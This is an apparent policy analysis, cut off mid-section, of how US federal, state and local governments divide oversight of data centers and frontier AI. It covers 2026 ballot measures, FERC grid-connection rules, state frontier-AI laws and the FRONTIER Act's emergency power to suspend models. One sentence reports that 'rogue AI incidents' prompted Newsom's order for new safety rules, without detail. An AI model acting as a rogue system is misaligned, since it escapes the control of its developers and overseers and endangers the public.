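On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They went against data centers on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra layer of review for industrial projects.

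Ohio accounted for 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In a poll the month before, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction. Ohio already has more than 200 data centers, so many of these voters were familiar with them.

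The total overstates the legal effect. Some of the seven Illinois measures and one in New Jersey were only advisory. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, passed a measure requiring a public vote before the city can approve any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. It doesn't ban any project, but according to Ballotpedia, a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus there, which will now need approval from voters as well as the council.

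Some local fights involve companies that build frontier models. Ballotpedia's list of measures includes one linked to a $15 billion campus that the developer Vantage plans for OpenAI and Oracle in Wisconsin. The campus would cover 670 acres and need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors produce.

### Who controls the connection to the grid?

A data center with a building permit still needs power, and the federal government has a stronger claim to authority there. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Wright asked FERC to write a national rule for connecting "large loads" (users of 20 megawatts or more) to the transmission system. FERC had historically left such connections to the states. The secretary can propose a rule, but FERC decides whether to adopt it. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large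 Load Interconnection*, Wright wanted standard studies and deposits for every applicant, faster treatment for users that agree to cut their demand when supplies are short, and users to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

State regulators objected strongly. Their national association told FERC that "There is no regulatory gap" (Camacho 2026, *‘The absolute edge of precedent’*). It cited Ohio, where the state commission had approved terms requiring large data centers to sign long contracts, pay for a minimum amount of power whether or not they use it, put up collateral and pay a fee if they leave. Those terms drove off speculative projects and sharply reduced the utility's forecast of future demand, so the state's customers were less likely to pay for power lines that nobody would use.

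Mark Christie, a former FERC chair appointed by Trump, called Wright's proposal "bad law" and "bad policy" and warned that forcing data centers on unwilling communities would lead to outright bans. The Democratic governor of Pennsylvania and the Republican governor of Virginia supported faster connections but wanted any federal standard to be a minimum that states could exceed. They also pointed out that a 20-megawatt threshold could cover many big-box stores as well as data centers. Joshua Macey, a law professor at Yale, thought FERC did have the legal authority, and blamed special interests and outdated regulation for much of the shortage of long-distance lines.

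On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend or change their rules for large electricity users within 60 days. It listed five subjects for reform, including faster studies, protecting other customers from paying the costs of serving large users, and new services for users that can cut their demand. It didn't impose a single rule, because the regions differ and some had already made more progress. FERC claimed exclusive authority over transmission service for large users, but left to the states the terms of retail sales, the choice of who may sell power, and the siting and construction of data centers (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions*, 2026).

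The threat of stronger federal action remains. FERC left Wright's proposal open, and commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). But in its next ruling on a major plan, on October 9, FERC rejected most of a proposal by the grid operator PJM, partly because PJM's way of cutting power to data centers that had not brought new generation intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November the operators filed new proposals. PJM's would combine the study of requests from large users and new power plants in one yearlong review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

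More than a year after Wright's letter, the country still has no national rule for connecting data centers to the grid. That seems slow compared with the AI industry's plans, but the fate of the Energy Department's first power line corridors suggests that a careful division of authority may last longer than a quick federal takeover would have.

The Trump administration has been cautious about overriding state and local siting decisions. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) is an order to speed up federal permits and make federal land available, but it doesn't displace local zoning. In December 2025, Trump requested a bill that would preempt state AI laws but spare most state rules on data center infrastructure. If Congress passed such a bill, a state could still refuse to permit a data center where a company trains a model, but it could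 lose most of its power over how the company develops the model.

### Is siting power a check on frontier AI?

Some supporters of data center moratoria are worried about AI itself. Senator Sanders, who introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national pause on data center construction, told Politico that slowing down would give people time to understand AI's effects on jobs, privacy and children, "and existential threats as well". Investors also take local opposition seriously. Two days after the midterm elections, seven of the largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in market value, although the market recovered some of its losses the next day and Democratic gains in Congress probably worried investors for other reasons too. Analysts expect several newly elected governors to slow construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could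 zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026).

The power to delay a data center gives a community leverage, because companies need enormous amounts of computing to train and run frontier models. A community that can reject a project can also bargain for quieter cooling equipment, limits on water use, or a promise that other customers' bills won't rise. Ohio's contract terms show that a state can win substantial protections for those customers. Elected officials can bargain in public before construction starts, an opportunity most landowners on a gas pipeline route don't have.

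Siting power is a weak check on AI models, mainly because it provides no information about them. A zoning application describes power use, water use, traffic and noise, but not what a model can do. The same building could train a frontier model one month and process online orders the next. Most planning boards also have nobody who could evaluate a model. A board that required safety tests as a condition of approval would probably be sued, since courts generally expect such conditions to relate to the effects of the land use.

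A moratorium also affects careful and careless companies alike. It stops new construction, but companies can keep training models in the data centers they already have. If anything, it favors the companies that built first, which aren't necessarily the safest.

Developers can also leave. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that they may respond to a ban by choosing a neighboring state with weaker protections. The institute, which is critical of the industry, sees this as a reason for federal involvement. Data centers can move more easily than wind farms because they need power, water and fiber-optic cable but no particular landscape. Moving helps developers less as more states pause, and Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Long and Webb that the industry worried less about New York itself than about the precedent. Companies could still build abroad during a national pause, and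 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objects that such a pause would give China the lead in AI.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if legislators use the time to gather data and make companies share information with residents. New York's order includes a plan for its year-long pause, but the rules the state is writing cover data centers, not the models they run.

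Authority over a site gives a community real influence over harms near it, but is a poor way to control risks that would be the same at any location.

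## How far do the energy lessons carry over to frontier AI?

A county can judge the noise from a data center better than a federal agency can, but it cannot judge or contain a model that people use in every state. The economic principle behind Fu and Phillips-Robins's analysis explains the difference: a matter belongs to the most local government that can manage it and bears all the effects of its decisions.

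The condition about effects matters because governments tend to overlook people who can't vote for them. *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism*, a law journal article on pollution, argues that regulators weigh costs and benefits badly because they ignore those that fall outside their borders. Setting rules at too high a level of government can make people pay for more protection than they would have chosen, but the article regards this overprotection as the easier mistake to correct.

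Congress has not applied the principle consistently to air and water, though both cross state lines. The economist Oates points out in *Environmental Federalism* that Congress ordered a single set of air quality standards for the whole country in 1970, but two years later left each state to set standards for the water within its borders.

### Matching a power line and a model to a government

A power line affects more than one state but not the whole country, so neither state nor federal government matches the scale of the problem. Lyons (2016), in *Protecting States in the Brave New World of Energy Federalism*, describes most energy markets as regional, but the United States has no regional governments. Grid operators such as PJM are a partial substitute, as are the siting compacts that Congress has allowed neighboring states to form since 2005.

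Moving a decision to a higher level of government doesn't guarantee that anyone will count all its effects. The federal formula in the Transource case left out the higher prices that many Pennsylvanians would pay. *Environmental Federalism's Tug of War Within* explains that such disputes are hard to settle because they involve both land use, where local claims are strongest, and harm that crosses borders, where national claims are strongest. Solving them therefore often requires authority at both levels.

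Little about a frontier model is local apart from the data centers. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a market for these models with large up-front costs, a low cost for each extra customer, and much the same product for everyone. Harm from a model can also reach people anywhere, so no state bears all the effects of regulating it or of leaving it alone. Neither does the United States, because many users and possible victims live abroad.

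The uses of AI are different because a state government knows its own schools, police forces and mortgage lenders, and its residents bear most of the consequences of a bad rule about them. The principle therefore supports giving the national government authority over how general-purpose models are built, and states authority over many of the ways people use them. But it only identifies the best-placed government, and doesn't settle what the others should do if that government fails to act.

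### Where the comparison breaks down

A state that refuses a pipeline keeps it from everyone farther along the route. State AI rules usually spread to other states instead, because a company that changes its practices for one state tends to change them for all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, described the states' AI initiatives as having "national ripple effects". No state can cut off its neighbors' access to a model, so there is less need for the kind of federal override that Congress gave gas companies. The case for a national rule is stronger when the rule affects how a company trains a model, since no company could afford to train a separate model for each state. A company can more easily adapt a finished product to the user's location.

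A pipeline lasts for decades, so a two-year review is a small part of its life, and a mistake in the route is expensive. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, so a review as slow as FERC's would often end after the model was out of date. This is a reason not to copy energy permits at any level of government. Rapid change also makes a detailed federal ceiling risky, because Congress can be slow to repair its own statutes. It took twelve years to settle whether FERC could act after a state refused a power line. States have moved faster on AI. According to the dates in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, Illinois enacted its law just over nine months after California's, with an audit requirement that California had left out.

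Energy projects can also do permanent damage, as the owners of the Pennsylvania maple farm learned, but the damage mostly stays near the route. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither a court order nor a fine can undo the release. This supports a decision before release, and one that applies nationwide, because weights published from the most permissive state reach all the others. The argument is much weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic could with Fable 5 as soon as the government's letter arrived.

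Energy regulators also had much longer to learn their subject. Wisconsin and New York passed the first state utility laws in 1907, and by 1920 nearly every state had one, Lyons notes. When Congress gave a federal commission authority over interstate electricity in 1935, many states already had experienced regulators. Neither the states nor the federal government has that kind of experience with AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to find it far easier than states to hire people who can evaluate models, though in 2025 they thought the United States had a long way to go to match Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI has since signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. All this favors gathering scarce specialists in one federal office, but it is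 a weaker reason to abolish state rules before that office has much of a record.

Local objections to pipelines get much of their moral force from eminent domain, and nothing comparable is at stake when Congress overrides a state's deadline for reporting AI incidents. That makes federal control of AI easier to justify. But people who own land on a pipeline route get a notice, can become parties to the case and can go to court, while the people an AI model might harm are scattered and don't know they are at risk. Pipeline companies also have to apply for a certificate, partly because they need it to take land, whereas AI developers don't have to apply for anything unless a law requires it. Accountability in AI will therefore have to depend more on published reports and independent checks than on hearings for local residents.

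R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* gives another reason to distrust the energy comparison. It argues that AI involves speech and interstate commerce much more than older technologies did, so some state laws may violate the First Amendment or the dormant Commerce Clause. The speech point is a good one, and none of the pipeline cases deals with it. But the First Amendment limits every level of government, including Congress, so it doesn't settle which level should regulate AI companies.

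### Do the usual reasons for preemption apply?

Fu and Phillips-Robins found three main reasons why Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies: to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from imposing its preferences on the rest, and to use federal expertise. In September 2025 they thought only the need for expertise, mainly in developing general-purpose models and assessing their extreme risks, made a strong case for federal action on AI.

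They called the threat of conflicting state laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized". In 2024, 41 states had passed 107 laws directly about AI, but most were narrow. Twenty-two states, for example, had barred using AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Only Colorado had put significant duties on developers. The R Street Institute counts more than 180 AI-related laws in 2025, although the two counts may not cover the same things.

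California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws since then, and the finding has held up so far. New York's original bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The governor's amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized", and Crowell & Moring reported that one developer had released a governance framework designed to fit all three.

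Legislators reached this agreement partly by dropping the more demanding provisions. CSIS compared six state bills with three other frameworks and found that none of the newer bills kept the shutdown requirement from the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Before their bills became law, lawmakers in New York and California also removed a requirement for outside evaluation.

The remaining differences add work but don't force a company to break one law to obey another. Only Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, Wilson Sonsini notes. New York lets regulators write further rules, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A company can generally comply everywhere by meeting the strictest version of each duty, but those duties may become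 stricter over time. DLA Piper (2026) found that where California and New York differed, Illinois legislators generally chose the more robust provision. If later states do the same, the burden will grow with each new law even though no two laws conflict.

California may now be moving away from the common model. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. One sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as a state framework for assessing models. The other creates a register of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on bars unregistered auditors from doing audits needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, but a software trade association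 warned that a California-specific regime could add to fragmentation. SB 53 doesn't require audits, but if California added that requirement, a company might have to find auditors acceptable to both California and Illinois.

Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order followed alarm over rogue AI incidents and revives parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's 2026 article of the same title. CSIS's account of growing agreement ends in June, before any of this happened. Conflict will be more likely if the agencies bring back requirements that other states have rejected.

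The clearest example of Congress restraining an outlier is Vermont, which passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that such a response makes sense when a state's rule is unusual, is flawed in substance, and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Colorado's 2024 AI Act arguably met the first two conditions, but no other state copied it and Colorado has since repealed it. California's frontier law is close to a national standard, but largely because two other big states adopted most of it, so it is hard to call California an outlier.

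Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that Congress start by separating the development of AI from its use. This follows from the matching principle, but the boundary would be hard to police. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*, which favors a strong state role, points out that states can use their spending and their rules for industries that use AI to influence how companies govern their models. For example, a state that refused to buy any model without an independent audit would be deciding about its own use of AI, but it would also give developers a strong reason to change how they work. Judges have had similar trouble separating safety from economics in the nuclear cases.

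### The case for state action

The practical case for state authority is that states are passing laws and Congress isn't. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president ought to be passing something similar but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Fu and Phillips-Robins accept that states may legislate when Congress is stuck, either to force it to act or to show that an idea works. Car emissions rules followed that course in the 1960s. Manufacturers wanted California treated as a special case, but they asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits.

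Rubenstein argues more broadly that the country is far from agreeing on what AI policy should aim for, and that until it does, divided authority keeps any one institution from having unchecked control. Rubenstein values federalism for its adaptability rather than its efficiency, and doesn't assume that the states will get AI right.

States can also experiment with policy. Hung objected that the ten-year ban would have prevented such experiments as well as displacing existing laws. There is some support for this in energy policy. Lyons writes that a federal program that pays customers to use less electricity at peak times began with the states. With its audits, Illinois will try an idea that legislators in the other two states considered and dropped.

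But state AI laws are hard to test by comparing states. A developer that hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law sells the same model in Indiana, so comparing safety in the two states can't show whether audits work. Illinois can still learn whether there are enough competent auditors, what an audit costs, and whether audits find problems the company had missed.

States also learn less if they all pass the same law, as OpenAI wants them to. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a single set of rules. Lehane also argues that states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts. The three frontier laws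 are compatible with that, since none requires state officials to test a model.

### One state's rules, everyone's product

A state law that reaches the whole country is hard to justify to people who had no vote on it. *Horizontal Federalism and the Problem of Extraterritoriality in Energy Policy* (Kolodny 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes this complaint about energy. California has about 12 percent of the country's population, but its carbon rules can raise fuel prices in neighboring states that depend on its refineries. Seventeen other states and the District of Columbia follow its low-emission vehicle rules, and many manufacturers build all their cars to meet them. Voters in Iowa have little hope of changing a California law, so Kolodny considers such a law less accountable than a federal one. Exported policies also make the states' experiments less informative,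 because it becomes hard to tell which state's law caused what.

Legal scholar Kevin Frazier applies similar reasoning to AI. In a Yale Journal on Regulation essay, he argues that each state's authority ends at its border, and that neither wealth nor population entitles a state to stand in for the federal government. *Kevin Frazier Testimony*, a statement to a House committee, treats regulation of frontier models as a national matter because these models threaten security and economic stability.

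The argument has been weak as constitutional law since the Supreme Court's pork ruling, although Kolodny thinks the divided opinions leave room for further challenges. It is stronger as a complaint about accountability, but how strong depends on what the state's rule does to people elsewhere. Nevadans pay more for gasoline because of a California rule. A safety plan that an AI company publishes to comply with California law costs them very little, and they can read it too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also based in California, so SB 53 largely regulates in-state companies, whereas the pork law reached farms in other states. The objection would be much stronger if California made developers delay a release or alter a model, because people elsewhere would then have to wait or get a different product.

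Leaving companies unregulated also affects other states. If California had passed no law and one of its companies released a dangerous model, Iowans would bear some of the risk without having had any say.

Some of Kolodny's energy examples are also weaker than others. The paper includes New York among the states that have used section 401 to block infrastructure for reasons unrelated to water quality, but that is hard to prove for the Constitution pipeline, where a federal court accepted the state's stated reason for refusing. Kolodny advises Congress against legislating in new areas solely to preempt the states, which is close to what the ten-year AI ban would have done.

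### How much can the energy record support?

The energy cases are few, and most are well known because they ended up in court. Transource is a single ruling that binds one circuit, and FERC has never used its backstop authority to permit a power line. The record also overrepresents projects that got far enough to be documented. For example, the 27-month average for long gas pipelines includes only those that received a certificate, so it leaves out projects that companies abandoned earlier.

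Pipelines and power lines are also hard to compare because they differ in much more than who approves them. Companies finance them differently and have different reasons to build them, and buried pipes are less visible than towers. Federal siting probably helped pipelines, but the difference in miles built does not show how much.

Comparisons within one technology are more reliable. New York's siting office approved wind and solar projects faster than the board it replaced, though it inherited some half-finished work, and the interstate pipeline process had a better reputation for efficiency than the in-state one. These examples suggest a single decision-maker saves time, but they don't show whether it leads to better decisions.

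State frontier AI laws are meant to prevent rare catastrophes, and the siting cases contain little evidence about preventing them. Reactor safety is the closest precedent, but a federal agency has regulated it since the commercial industry began, so there is no state-run American system to compare it with. This record therefore doesn't show whether one AI regulator or several would be more likely to notice a dangerous model in time.

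The record is more useful on how officials and companies respond to particular rules, because court files and agency orders often show those responses directly. Tolling orders arose from the rehearing requirement, and one-year limits gave states a reason to refuse applications early. An AI statute with a similar deadline or route to court would give regulators much the same incentives.

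## Which level of government can credibly do which part of AI oversight?

Overseeing frontier AI involves several jobs, most of which need different mixes of legal power, expertise and political will. The table lists eight of these jobs, with the level of government that could most credibly do each, the closest energy precedent, and the hardest objection to answer.

| Job | Level best placed | Energy precedent | Strongest objection |
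|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards for developing models | Federal, mostly as a floor | The NRC's categories, under which states must copy some rules and may exceed others | A stricter state rule can change the product for users everywhere |
| Testing before release | Federal | Reactor safety reviews | One testing office can become a bottleneck and keep its findings secret |
| Blocking a release | Federal | FERC's exclusive power over interstate gas pipelines | One official could punish a disfavored company, or never refuse anyone |
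| Audits | Federal licensing of auditors; states may require audits | The NRC's regular reviews of state radiation programs | Developers choose and pay their auditors |
| Incident reports | Federal and state together | FERC's single record of a pipeline's federal permits | Every extra copy of a sensitive report could leak |
| Enforcement | Federal and state together | Agreement States, which license and inspect under their own laws | Fifty attorneys general may read one rule differently |
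| Liability for harm | State | The Silkwood lawsuit | A jury in one state can in effect set a national rule |
| Rules on use | State and local | State decisions on whether a nuclear plant is needed | A rule on use can force changes to the model itself |

### Reasons for this division

Testing whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge that few state officials can get, so it is a federal job. Federal testers now lack the authority to demand a model. A statute could give them that authority and require them to publish what they safely can. Senators negotiating a bill disagree about who should run the tests, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants to require developers to work with government experts.

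The power to block a release belongs at the same level. If one state barred a model, someone using it elsewhere could still harm that state's residents. The danger is that one official would hold great power over a handful of companies. FERC almost never refused a pipeline, which suggests the opposite danger, that the official would be too reluctant to block a release. Prompt court review helps much more against misuse of the power than against reluctance to use it, because judges seldom order an agency to refuse approval.

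There is a strong case for federal standards, but a weak one for making every standard a ceiling that states cannot exceed. Congress could decide rule by rule whether states may be stricter, as the NRC does. Definitions and report formats should be the same everywhere, since differences add cost without adding safety. Only the federal government should set rules that would change how a company trains its model, because no company could train a separate model for each state. States could still set shorter reporting deadlines or require more frequent audits.

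A federal office is also better placed than a state to judge whether an auditor is competent. If it licensed auditors, a state could require an audit by any licensed firm. Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the problem of developers paying their own auditors, but auditors will still want repeat business.

Incident reports and enforcement are the easiest jobs for the federal and state governments to share. A state emergency agency can't retrieve a stolen model, but it can use a report of the theft because it may have to help a hospital that someone attacks with the model. A state attorney general can enforce a duty to report incidents or follow a published safety plan without knowing how to evaluate a model, because the office only has to determine whether the company complied. If all the attorneys general enforce the same federal law, federal courts can settle their disagreements about it.

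States have handled compensation for injured people even in nuclear power, where the federal government controls safety. A jury may know less than an agency about building a safe model, but it decides after harm has happened, often with evidence no regulator has seen. Rules on how AI is used belong to the states under the matching principle, and the main House bills would mostly leave them there.

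### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States would keep their general laws, injury law and rules on anything that happens after a company deploys a model. In return, developers would have federal duties similar to those in the state frontier laws, and the largest would need auditors licensed by CAISI.

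According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the laws Trahan's office expected the draft to displace included the three frontier laws, a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Other cases would be harder, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a chatbot law. It would probably survive if it governed how companies offer chatbots to the public, but might not if it required changes to how they train them.

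Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.

The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models and introduced them in July as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license independent verifiers. Its duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years:

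- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
- A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set conditions on what their own agencies buy. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, now supports the bill, according to the same office's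 *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

The new preemption clause is narrower, but it has no expiry date and covers more companies than the federal duties do. It protects developers of AI models of any size, so a state could not demand a catastrophic-risk plan from a company too small for the federal rules. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither the Under Secretary nor a state could bring it under these rules, and Congress would have to act.

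The clause bars states from imposing "new" obligations, and that word could also cause trouble. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, but a state could argue that a law already in force imposes no new obligations.

On November 19, Trahan proposed revisions that would make the federal rules a floor, which would address Carson's main complaint. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline, so it is too early to tell whether a missed deadline would trigger a default outcome or who could sue.

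The Senate draft would give the federal government the most power. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Klobuchar are negotiating it. Stan reported in September that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The federal government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and federal law would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the federal government should have.

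These proposals will lapse unless they pass both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on July 23. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, so these texts matter mainly as starting points for 2027.

### Is anyone in charge until the federal rules work?

After the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating some electricity sales in 1927, Congress took eight years to fill the gap. A preemption clause that takes effect before the federal rules do would create a similar gap on purpose. Suppose the president had signed the June draft on July 1, 2027:

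| Date | What the draft requires or ends |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | State laws on model development lose their force |
| December 28, 2027 | CAISI must have a system for receiving incident reports |
| July 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published their frameworks and hired a licensed auditor |
| January 1, 2029 | Second audit |
| July 1, 2029 | Third audit |
| January 1, 2030 | Fourth audit |
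| July 1, 2030 | The federal duties, the preemption and CAISI's authority all end |

Four audits fit. A fifth would fall due on the day the requirement expired.

Even four is a generous count, because the July 2028 deadline is only for hiring an auditor, and the draft sets no date for the auditor's report. Before anyone could hire an auditor, CAISI would have to write licensing rules and license one, with no deadline for either. The first audit would have little to examine, since developers could wait until the July 2028 deadline to publish their frameworks. Few firms would build an expensive auditing business for a requirement that lasts two years.

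Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, six months before the federal one in this example. If the draft displaced the Illinois law, as Trahan's office expected, it would delay the first required audits. For up to 180 days, developers would also have a federal duty to report incidents but possibly no federal system to receive the reports.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Its preemption would begin at once, but developers would have up to a year to publish frameworks and hire their first outside auditors. Very large developers wouldn't need a licensed verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for clients, and the bill sets no deadline for that licensing. Carson predicted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the verification market would take years to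 set up. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission hands authority to an Agreement State only after reviewing the state's program. Congress could likewise move authority over AI from the states to the federal government one subject at a time, once the replacement for each set of state rules was ready. State reporting rules would lapse when the federal reporting system opened, and state audit rules would lapse when enough licensed auditors were available.

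### What happens if an agency misses its deadline?

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licensing of verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. The Act sets no consequence for missing that deadline. If the rules were late, developers would still have to publish frameworks after a year, but without minimum requirements they could largely choose what to include.

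Energy deadlines often set a default for when they are missed. For example, a state that is late with a water quality decision loses its power to make that decision. For the AI rules, the most useful default would be that state law applies until the federal rule exists. Companies that want a single standard would then press the Under Secretary to finish the federal rule.

It is harder to choose a default for late reviews when the government has the power to block releases. If a developer could release its model once the review period ended, it would gain by answering questions slowly. If it had to wait until the government finished, an understaffed office could hold up every new model. The Senate negotiators could avoid most of both problems by pausing the review period whenever the developer owes information and letting the release go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

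The June draft sets no deadline for most of its rules, and the Commerce Department's power to write the transparency rules would expire after three years.

### When may the government step in?

A federal court spent much of the *Piedmont* case on what Congress meant by "withheld", and a phrase in the FRONTIER Act's emergency power could be as hard to interpret. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so any model that presents a catastrophic risk arguably presents an imminent one.

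On this broad reading, the Secretary could suspend a model even if a licensed verifier had found that its benefits outweighed its risks. On a narrower reading, the harm itself must be close. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, because otherwise "imminent" would add very little. But the Secretary would act first, and the broad reading would bind the company until a judge rejected it.

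The same phrase limits other officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That would prevent a repeat of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic only if the government gave that risk as its reason. The Commerce Department had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses, and a future Secretary could cite espionage. Courts would then have to decide which reason was the real one, as they did in the nuclear cases.

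The June draft contains no power to block a model, so the government would still rely on export controls and informal pressure.

Neither bill covers the case where the federal government does nothing. In electricity, the federal government can step in when states fail to act, and an AI law could usefully give states that role when the federal government fails to act. A clause might let states enforce their own audit laws if the Under Secretary has licensed no verifier within 18 months of enactment. A fixed deadline and a count of licensed verifiers would leave much less room for legal dispute than terms like "withheld" or "imminent".

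### How soon can a judge look?

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the government served it on the company. The steps after that are these:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the order comes first.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing.
3. The Secretary holds the hearing and decides within 30 days of the request. The government must show its evidence and has the burden of proof.
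4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

Until there is a final order, the company can go to court only with a constitutional claim, so it might have to wait about six weeks for an ordinary hearing before a judge. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, so a similar shutdown under this procedure could easily end before any court examined the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court could review it on non-constitutional grounds.

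This resembles FERC's tolling orders, though the FRONTIER Act is fairer because it sets a fixed limit on the delay, bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts, and gives the company written reasons. But a Secretary who wanted only to delay a company's launch might need no more than six weeks.

The argument for the wait is that, without it, a judge would have to rule on a technical question before anyone had prepared a record. If the danger were real, suspending the order hastily could do permanent damage. A compromise would be to let a judge consider suspending the order once the hearing has ended or 20 days have passed, whichever comes first.

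The bill does less for everyone else. People whom a model might endanger could not request an order or challenge the Secretary's refusal to issue one. A licensed verifier would have to report an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, but the public would see only final orders.

Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a related complaint that the company still decides first whether to release a risky model. The bill treats a model as acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer would apply that test to its own model, and the Secretary could step in only if the danger was imminent.

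### Can the states enforce the rules?

Under both bills, state attorneys general could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) presents this as cooperative federalism, in which several enforcers apply a single standard so that the federal government isn't "a single point of failure". This is a good reason for sharing enforcement, though several details weaken it.

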